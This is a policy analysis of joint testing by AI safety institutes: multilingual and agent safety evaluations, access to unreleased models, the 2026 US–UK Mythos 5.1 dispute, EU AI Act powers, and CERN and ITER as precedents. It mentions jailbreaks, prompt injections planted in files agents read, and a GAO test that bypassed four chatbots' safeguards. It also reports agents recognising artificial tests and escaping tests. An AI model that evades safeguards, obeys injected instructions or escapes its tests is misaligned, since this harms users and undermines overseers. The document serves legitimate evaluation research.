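On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore used the same examples as the United States, but its first score was 6.5 points lower. The three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the software's limit on how much the model could write. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

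If the three governments had already agreed to accept each other's results, Britain and the United States would have had to accept the 89.9% figure. The institutes found the problem only because all three had run the same test and were willing to share how they got their results.

On SQuAD2.0, the American team scored 9.4 points higher than the British team because it spent more time improving the instructions it gave the model. The British score is a better guide to what an ordinary user would get, and the American one to what the model can do with skilled prompting. The institutes concluded that it helps to report a range of scores across different prompts. They also discussed registering methods before a test so that nobody could adjust them after seeing the results.

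Only the US institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had supplied the examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. Members decided they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and a cybersecurity test

The Network's next exercise followed that conclusion, and its members presented a summary in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the language tests. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Some of the prompts were harmless, so a model couldn't do well just by refusing everything.

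Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with the prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. People who knew the language then reviewed the responses, and their verdict overrode the AI judge's when the two differed.

On average, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report doesn't specify which model got which score. Both models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, though every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

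On privacy, both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in some other languages. One model's English score was about 14% below its best score in another language. Testing only in English would have missed weaknesses elsewhere, but it would also have understated how well the models did on privacy.

The reviewers also found that the automated judge made many mistakes. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In many of these cases, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

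Reviewers needed local knowledge as well as fluency to spot some problems. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt refusal would have been impolite, the models tended to refuse indirectly, so a grader looking for "I can't help with that" might miss the refusal. The Canadian reviewers, who judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016.

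These results are only indicative, because most languages had few reviewers and the published scores come from a single run per language. In the institutes' checks, three runs in English and two in Japanese gave similar results, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own set-ups.

The cybersecurity half covered fewer languages but was logistically more demanding. Britain's AISI ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" tasks in which an agent has to find a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. It also used an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. The model had ten attempts at each item, which produced 800 Cybench runs across English and Korean and 130,000 runs on the French benchmark. Japan separately compared Japanese and English.

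The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), gives no success rates for this half. It reports that members spent less time than in the pilot working out why their figures differed, because they had agreed on their prompts beforehand and read all the results in Inspect. France also gave its partners a benchmark it had built for its own use.

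### Testing agents

The Network published results from its agent tests on 17 July 2025, alongside a meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the exercise at length. The US institute did not take part.

Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its agents worked with simulated tools, such as an email account that couldn't send real messages, on tasks of three kinds:

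- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or website that the agent reads contains a malicious instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.
- The user asks for something harmless that a careless agent could get wrong, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password.

The institutes tested two models on 156 tasks in nine languages, producing about 2,800 runs to review. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. The smaller model averaged 23%. These figures are much lower than those from the February exercise, although the models and tasks were different.

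The larger model's 54% failure rate doesn't measure how often it behaved dangerously, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it couldn't operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous, overcautious or not very capable. France's institute wrote a different grading prompt that also recorded failed tool calls, which would help to separate these cases.

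Automated grading got worse too. One judge model disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of the runs, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. The disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the human reviewers. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classed this as harmless.

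Translation was harder than in February because the institutes had to translate software as well as prompts. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent couldn't find the person and might fail for a reason unrelated to safety. Translation errors like this probably explain some of the variation in results between languages.

Some agents also seemed to notice that the situation was artificial. One invented an identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Reviewers found at least seven such cases in English alone. The institutes recommended making the tools more realistic.

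### Why one model gets different scores

AISI led the cybersecurity half of the July exercise, which examined the problem that had surprised the institutes in the pilot. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia's testers ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks, then changed one setting at a time to see how much the score moved. They used a version of Cybench written by the US institute, which did not take part in the exercise.

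**The choice of test** mattered more than anything else. In one set of baseline runs, the stronger model (Seah and colleagues call it Model E) solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks but only 10.5% of Cybench tasks. Both are cybersecurity tests, so a report that a model "solved two-thirds of cyber tasks" means little unless it names the benchmark.

Better instructions in the prompt had raised the American score in the pilot. In this exercise, extra instructions about reasoning didn't help, and Model E's Intercode score fell to about 62%. A fuller statistical analysis found that changing the prompt had no significant effect. An institute therefore can't assume that a prompt that helps one model on one test will help with other models or tests.

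The agents normally had one tool for running Python programs and others for typing commands. When the testers removed the Python tool, the agents often found that they could run Python from the command line instead, but this took far more work. On Intercode, the weaker Model F used 120 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). An institute with a tight token limit might have recorded many more failures.

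More tokens don't always help. Model E used its full allowance of 2.5 million tokens on 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the allowance made almost no difference. Judging by the transcripts, it often kept returning to a plan that had already failed.

Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, and Model F did the same on 45. Scores therefore depend a good deal on how repeated attempts are counted. Going from one attempt to five made the average more certain, but going from five to ten added little.

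Temperature is an adjustable setting that controls how varied a model's output is. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% from the lowest to the highest temperature tested. Model F's score barely changed, probably because its other settings already limited how varied its output could be.

Human and automated judges differed in their scoring, and some tasks were also broken. One told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test environment couldn't reach. An institute that removes such tasks will report a higher score than one that doesn't notice them.

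**Chance.** Even if two institutes agreed on all of this, they could still get different scores. Suppose each gives a model 200 independent tasks, and the model passes 60% at one institute and 66% at the other. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by luck, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

At the usual 95% level, chance alone could explain a gap of up to 1.96 standard errors, or about 9.4 points. The observed gap is only 6 points, so the institutes have no good evidence of a real difference. With the same scores, each would need about 500 tasks before a 6-point gap became significant at that level.

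The British and American scores on SQuAD2.0 also differed by 9.4 points, but that benchmark has thousands of questions and the margins of error were under half a point, so chance can't explain the gap. The agent tests had only 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. By the same formula, two languages with pass rates near 46% would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

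The formula assumes independent tasks. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks provide less evidence than 200 separate tasks, because the model may find all ten attempts at a task easy or hard for the same reason. A good argument for joint tests is that when both institutes use the same questions, they can compare results question by question and detect smaller differences.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

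For the July exercise, Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. It also translated and reviewed the Swahili tests and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority in this division of work. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and model access that a test needs. An institute may have one without the other, and if it has only design authority, someone else can decide whether its test runs again.

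The joint exercises also divide authority over test design into two levels. An institute may write tasks for another institute's test or set the rules of a test. Kenya wrote tasks, while Singapore wrote the guide for human reviewers and led the analysis.

To see whether this pattern was unique to Kenya, Adan and colleagues coded 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise. The table shows the roles they found. "Contributed" means that an institute did work such as translation, reviewing or analysis but had no documented model runs in that exercise.

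| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Contributed | Absent |
| Japan | Unknown | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Unknown | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Unknown | Contributed | Ran models |
| South Korea | Unknown | Contributed | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Contributed | Ran models |
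| Canada | Unknown | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Unknown | Contributed | Contributed |

In every exercise, the institutes coded as leads also ran models. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs, and since Canada is a rich country, national income can't fully explain which institutes ran models. Four institutes that didn't lead the July exercise still designed new parts of it, and of those four, only Kenya's didn't run models. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed.

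Adan and colleagues call Kenya's position "extractive collaboration", meaning that a participant contributes labour, data or some design work while others control the infrastructure. The term seems harsh for an exercise that brought Kenyan concerns into an international test and credited Kenyan staff as co-authors, but the practical point about control is sound. If Kenya's government wanted to repeat the fraud tests on a new model, nothing in the public record gives it a right to Singapore's help.

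Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. For open-weight models, this might not cost much. Of the twelve African evaluation projects they also studied, one by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI needed only about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips. A South African team used university computers and some rented cloud services. Both teams controlled their own design and infrastructure, and theirs were the only two projects that Adan and colleagues rated highly independent. They acknowledge that the link between control and independence is partly built into the rating, which counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

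The evidence cited here on the joint exercises is limited because it comes entirely from documents. The pilot report names only its three leads, so seven of the 29 records contain no known role. Reports may also describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, and a missing entry doesn't prove that an institute did nothing. The documents also can't show why Canada and Kenya didn't run models. They may have lacked the means, or agreed to concentrate on languages while others handled the computing.

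Official accounts disagree on who led the July exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists Japan as a lead, along with Britain and Singapore. Adan and colleagues record Japan as a contributor that ran no models. If the Australian account is right, Japan is an exception to the rule that leads run the models.

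They also point out that automated grading in July was least reliable for languages whose speakers had little control over the grading. This was true of Swahili, and of Telugu and Hindi, since India isn't a member of the Network. They don't claim that the lack of control caused the errors. The February results are a reason for caution, because the judge did worst in Japanese, even though Japan was one of the leads, and Swahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. A shortage of training data in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili may explain more of the July errors than the lack of control does. Still, Swahili speakers were needed to find those errors, and they would be well placed to help fix the grading.

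### What the members pooled

The exercises were most valuable where no institute could have done the work alone. Few governments employ people who can judge whether a model's response is safe in Telugu, Farsi and Korean. The pilot also needed at least two teams, because an institute checking its own score might never have noticed that its software was cutting the model off. The study of agent settings is a weaker case for joint work, because AISI could probably have run all of it, though six institutes shared in analysing the results.

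The members also produced material that others can use. Singapore's institute added the February test prompts and metrics to Moonshot, which is open-source. The Network's July 2026 guidance includes the practice of checking automated grades against human ones. Most of the fraud and leak tasks came from public benchmarks, so a government that wanted a secret test of an important model would need to write new tasks.

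The institutes didn't create a standing capacity to test. The published accounts describe no common budget, permanent joint team or shared pool of computers, and each exercise depended on staff lent by the members. That was enough for a few months of work on methods, but it would work poorly if governments had to assess a new model within two weeks.

The exercises didn't give members joint access to unreleased models either. All the named models had open weights, as did three of the four unnamed ones in July. The fourth, the larger model in the fraud and leak tests, didn't, but the report doesn't describe it as unreleased. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the US and British institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, but this was outside the Network's exercise.

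Joint testing has also slowed. The Network completed three exercises in about eight months, but Adan and colleagues had found no fourth by October 2026, fifteen months after the last one. Members have continued to meet and write guidance, but they have not published a joint test of any model released since the third exercise, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institutes would now get matching scores on a more capable agent.

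## Who controls access to unreleased models

The institutes could run most of their joint tests without permission because those tests used models that anyone could download. But the developer of an unreleased model can refuse to share it, and in September 2026 British officials had to consider the possibility that the developer's government could block access too.

### Levels of access

Ministers usually talk about access as something an institute either has or lacks, but an evaluator can have more or less of it.

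| Level | What the evaluator can do | What it can find | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would | What users can get from the model, including by tricking it | Abilities hidden behind refusals; rare behaviour |
| Safeguards removed | Send the same prompts to a version that rarely refuses | Something closer to the model's full abilities | Abilities the model doesn't show in tests |
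| Internal workings | Examine the model's parameters and internal activity, or retrain a copy | Hidden abilities; signs that the model recognises a test | Anything that current methods can't yet interpret |

Testers can learn a good deal about a model from ordinary queries. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, they got past the safeguards on all four and, in less than 12 hours of testing, obtained information from each that could help someone carry out an attack. They needed no special permission, but the public was already using the same products by then.

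Querying a model is much less useful for ruling out a danger than for finding one. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 conversations. With millions of users, this would happen every day, but an evaluator who holds 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). The evaluator would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance.

Testing a version without safeguards helps evaluators estimate what people could get from a model if somebody found a way around its safeguards or stole it. If a model answers 5% of dangerous biology questions with its safeguards on and 80% with them off, the 5% figure describes what most users can get, while the 80% figure is a better guide to what they could get in those cases.

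With access to the model's internal workings, an evaluator can also train a copy of it on a few examples of a task. If the copy then scores much higher, the original probably already had much of the ability that earlier tests didn't reveal. Developers guard this level of access most closely because of the risk of theft, which they can reduce by running the evaluator's tools on their own servers.

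An agent test with 100 tasks, ten attempts at each and three hours per attempt takes 3,000 hours of running time. To finish in five days, the evaluator must run 25 copies of the agent around the clock, and the developer decides whether to provide that much access.

### Who has to agree

A foreign institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer offers access and the US government does not block the offer. The institute must also accept the developer's terms on security and confidentiality.

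Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give AISI the power to demand a model. Ministers had shown little interest in passing any. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments of AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, AI minister Narayan replied that the government preferred to regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

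The US government can restrict access to AI models without a law on model testing. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and a related model, Fable. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report, says Washington acted after officials learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic then disabled the models for everyone, days after releasing them, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. A developer with this experience will probably take even an informal White House request seriously.

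### The British dispute of 2026

Britain had unusually good access in spring 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it limited the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, but AISI was able to test it. According to MLex's (2026) summary of the official results, Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated cyberattack, and it succeeded almost three-quarters of the time on other tasks that no model could do before April 2025.

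European governments knew much less. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. Even the German agency hadn't tested the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

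In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. An unnamed British government source told the Financial Times that AISI had not tested the model and that national security officials were worried. The source added that some officials suspected an American request, but nobody had confirmed this. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI had carried out pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week.

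AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. He stressed that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the most capable models. Anthropic's explanation does not fully account for AISI's exclusion. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that the company had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations but still let AISI test it.

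On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's two unnamed sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

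Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Sources in both governments are fairly good evidence of a request, but they don't establish when it began or whether the American review had a deadline. It is also unclear how a policy covering every new frontier model fits with AISI's test of Astra. US agencies may have finished reviewing Astra first, or they may have applied the policy unevenly.

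The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, and credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. In The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, Reuters attributes the news to the Telegraph and says that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

Narayan gave the first on-record confirmation the next day. He said Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, according to NDTV Profit. He also said that a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together, and that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

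This confirmed less than the headlines suggested. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named came from Google. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models.

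Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 since early September. At the time, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether skipping the tests was a single decision or a policy. Zvi's *AI #195* mentions that Anthropic had released another model, Claude Fable 5.2, by 19 November. Whether AISI received that model before its release would be better evidence than the minister's confidence.

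### Goodwill, law and bargaining power

A government without its own frontier developer can get access through goodwill, through law, or by having something the developer or its government wants.

| Source of access | What it can obtain before release | What it can't obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goodwill | Early access, sometimes without safeguards | Anything the developer or its government refuses |
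| EU law | Indirect pressure on developers to test properly | A clear right to test an unreleased model |
| Market power | A promise of access in return for sales | A model whose developer would rather lose the sales |
| Chips | Influence in wider negotiations | Quick access to a particular model |
| Expertise | Invitations from developers who want better tests | Access against the home government's wishes |

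The best argument for relying on developers' goodwill is that it has produced results. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer that wants this help has a reason to supply a good version of the model and answer the testers' questions, while one that has to comply may do only the minimum.

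Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 news by saying that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. The September dispute partly supports him. But if Britain had required a test before release, Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. It could have satisfied both by not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, and AISI still wouldn't have had access to the model.

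British policy still relies on companies' consent for access to unreleased models. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published around the start of December, the prime minister asked companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Budget added £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. This funding should make AISI's help more valuable, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept it.

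The EU has the strongest legal powers of any Network member. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to produce documents and other information. If the response is inadequate, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, so an EU evaluator could ask for much more than the ability to query the model.

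The AI Office has so far asked for information, sending its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on the 26th.) One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The other, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

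The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could then open investigations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

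The EU's powers under the AI Act are weakest before a model's release, which is when Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading of the Act could lead to the first court fights between the Commission and the companies. Even if the Commission won, it could act only after something had gone wrong and would still have no right to test every model in advance.

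A developer can also choose not to offer a model in the EU. Because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the AI Office would probably have had no right to evaluate it even after its release.

The law could still help indirectly. A developer that expects the AI Office to test its model on the first day of sales, and perhaps order changes, has good reason to find problems earlier and might even invite the office to look before release. This is the best argument for the EU's approach, and the incentive would apply to every developer selling in Europe without a minister having to lobby each one. But it depends on developers believing the office will use Article 92, and so far they have mainly seen it send questions.

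Governments can also bargain with access to their markets. A developer will weigh the sales it might lose by refusing a test against the trouble it might face at home for agreeing. The EU, with 27 member states, has much more leverage than Britain. A group of middle powers could also have more if its members agreed not to buy untested models for government use, though their own hospitals and companies might object.

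Reuters reports that five US companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. US allies matter more in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. But cutting off these exports to get one model tested would badly hurt the allies' own companies. The allies could more sensibly use their position to negotiate a broad technology agreement that gives their evaluators access to unreleased models.

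Britain hopes to gain influence by building more technology at home. Narayan planned to argue for this in his October speech, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The minister in the Lords had put the investment at £1.6 billion, most of it for an AI hardware plan. This is a small fraction of what Microsoft alone spends on infrastructure in a year, so Britain probably can't become much less dependent before the next dispute.

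Skilled evaluators are scarce, and AISI has more of them than most governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it should rely less on early access and more on this expertise, for instance by developing its Inspect software into an industry standard or researching how to verify what AI agents do. These projects would keep AISI useful during another dispute, but it couldn't use them to find out what was in an unreleased model.

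An institute that lost access to unreleased models could still test open-weight ones. The AI Security Institute found that, on cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Losing early access therefore mainly reduces a government's warning time. With a model like Mythos, though, those few months could be when banks and power companies most need to find and repair their weaknesses.

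Diplomacy seems to have been the main reason Britain regained access in October. Accounts of the reversal mention lobbying and a royal summit, but no legal threat. AISI's usefulness may have helped too, since US officials benefit from a second skilled team finding flaws in American models. Nobody has said publicly what persuaded the White House.

### Would another design have kept access?

A different institution would have helped in September 2026 only if it had changed what the White House wanted or was willing to do. The stated reason for the request was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, which applies to a shared laboratory or an international secretariat at least as much as to AISI.

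Adding members to the Network would not have given AISI the model, because the Network itself has no access to share. More members might even have made the White House more cautious about leaks. The best argument for this step-by-step approach is that it could have led to a compromise in which the US institute tested Mythos 5.1 first and promised to send its partners the main findings within, say, two weeks. Britain would have had a warning even without the model, and the United States would have kept its head start. But such a promise would be voluntary, so an administration worried about security could suspend it just when partners most needed the results.

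A joint laboratory's access to unreleased models would have depended on who owned it. A European laboratory that trained its own models would have had full access to those, but no better claim to Anthropic's. The White House would have seen an evaluation laboratory without the United States as another foreign partner, though one backed by more governments. Supporters of such a laboratory can fairly answer that a larger team would be more useful to developers than AISI is, and that ten governments complaining together are harder to ignore than one. Those are good reasons to expect a quicker reversal, but the White House might still have made the request.

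If the United States were a full partner and hosted the laboratory, the stated concern would be much weaker, because American officials could do their own review there alongside everyone else's. Of all the versions, this one would have had the best chance of keeping access. It would also leave the most sensitive decisions to the US government, which could order its companies to stop delivering models, or bar foreign nationals from using them, as it did in June.

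A standing body with a secretariat in Geneva or Basel couldn't have made Anthropic hand over a model, but it might have made the dispute less confusing. British officials spent part of September guessing whether the White House was involved, and most of what the public knows came from unnamed sources. Members of a standing body could agree to notify one another whenever they restrict a partner's access, with a reason and an end date. A government might still refuse access, but it would have to do so openly, and its partners could start preparing at once. The benefit is modest and realistic. The main objection is that the rule would bind only members, and a White House that rejects global AI rules would probably have stayed out or insisted on a broad exception for national security.

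The fourth design, national evaluation, worked as intended for the United States, which tested its own companies' models first and decided when its allies could see them. Supporters can add that Britain solved its problem by talking directly to Washington, probably faster than a large organisation could have agreed on a response. That argument is strong for a close ally with a respected institute, but much weaker for Kenya, or even for Germany, whose cyber agency couldn't test Mythos in April even though no American request was known to be preventing it.

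## Whether a joint facility can be built in time

Britain regained its access within weeks, but governments usually need years to build a laboratory together. Anthropic announced three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, so a joint facility agreed today would open to work with models that nobody has designed yet. The delay matters most for a laboratory that trains frontier models, because it has to catch up with companies that keep improving theirs. A facility that only tests models can write new tests as new models arrive, but it still has to open soon enough to be useful.

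Three joint projects give some idea of how long a joint facility takes to build: CERN, the fusion experiment ITER in southern France, and EuroHPC, which buys the EU's shared supercomputers.

| | CERN | ITER | EuroHPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First official proposal | December 1949 | 1985 | March 2017 |
| Legal start | September 1954 | October 2007 | Autumn 2018 |
| First machine running | 1957 | Planned for 2034 | April 2021 |
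| Cost | CHF 1.23bn from members in 2026 | €5bn expected in 2006; estimates have since about doubled | About €500m for JUPITER, its largest machine |
| Main decision rule | One vote per state; two-thirds majority for the budget | Unanimity on the total budget and cost shares | Commission and participating states each hold half the votes on buying machines |

### CERN began before it had a treaty

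CERN took about eight years from proposal to first accelerator, and its founders saved time by starting work before they had a treaty. Eleven countries set up a provisional council in early 1952. At its first meeting that May, according to CERN's timeline, the council invited bids to host the laboratory and appointed five officials, including one to lead the design of the first accelerator. It chose Geneva in October. Workers broke ground in May 1954, four months before the treaty came into force.

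CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) also bases each state's contribution on its average national income over three years, so members did not have to argue about money every year. Each state has one vote, and since 1971 the budget has needed approval from two-thirds of the states voting.

That rule could disadvantage the large contributors. Based on the shares in CERN's *2026 annual contributions*, the 17 smallest contributors among the 25 members pay about 23% of the total, yet together they could pass a budget that the other eight oppose. CERN has a partial safeguard. CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) shows that its finance committee, which advises the council, needed both two-thirds of the states and at least 51% of contributions to recommend how to divide the costs.

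CERN's next big accelerator was harder to agree on. In the 1960s the members wanted a machine too large for the Geneva site, and the contest to host it delayed the project by what CERN calls "a good two years". Britain withdrew from the project in 1968, and talks about a site for a reduced version broke down in 1969, according to Europhysics News (1976). John Adams, who led the project, then proposed building next to the existing laboratory and using the old accelerator to feed the new one. This was cheaper and removed the main reason for the dispute. Members approved the plan in February 1971, and the accelerator started up in June 1976, two years early according to CERN's *Council commissions the Super Proton Synchrotron*.

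States that want to test AI together could copy Adams by enlarging an institute that already has staff and secure rooms. Britain's AISI is the obvious candidate. But the other members would be paying to expand a British institution, so they would probably want guaranteed posts or votes in return.

### How ITER divided the work

ITER's members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They also lost time choosing among sites offered by Canada, France, Spain and Japan. In November 2003 European ministers chose Cadarache in France and, according to ITER's *28 June 2005*, compensated Spain by giving it the agency that manages Europe's contribution.

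That left Cadarache competing with Rokkasho in northern Japan. The New York Times (2004) reported that the US energy secretary had declared the Japanese site superior, and that the French prime minister had threatened to leave and build a reactor without the others. The French press suspected that Washington was rewarding Tokyo for its support in Iraq. Japan gave way in June 2005, after almost two years of negotiation. Physics World's *Europe beats Japan to ITER prize* reports that, in return, the EU promised to put €339 million towards projects in Japan and to support a Japanese site if the partners later built a demonstration reactor.

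When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost €5 billion over ten years and operation to begin in 2016 (CORDIS, *ITER parties sign agreement*). In July 2024, ITER's director-general gave new dates of 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for the main fusion experiments (Barabaschi, *The ITER Project*, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) puts the original cost at $10 billion after inflation and the later increases at another $10.4 billion.

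Part of the trouble is that members mostly contribute components rather than cash, which governments like because the contracts go to companies at home. A 2005 US law required American companies to make a share of ITER's high-technology components at least as large as the US share of the cost. But if one member delivers late, the others may have to wait.

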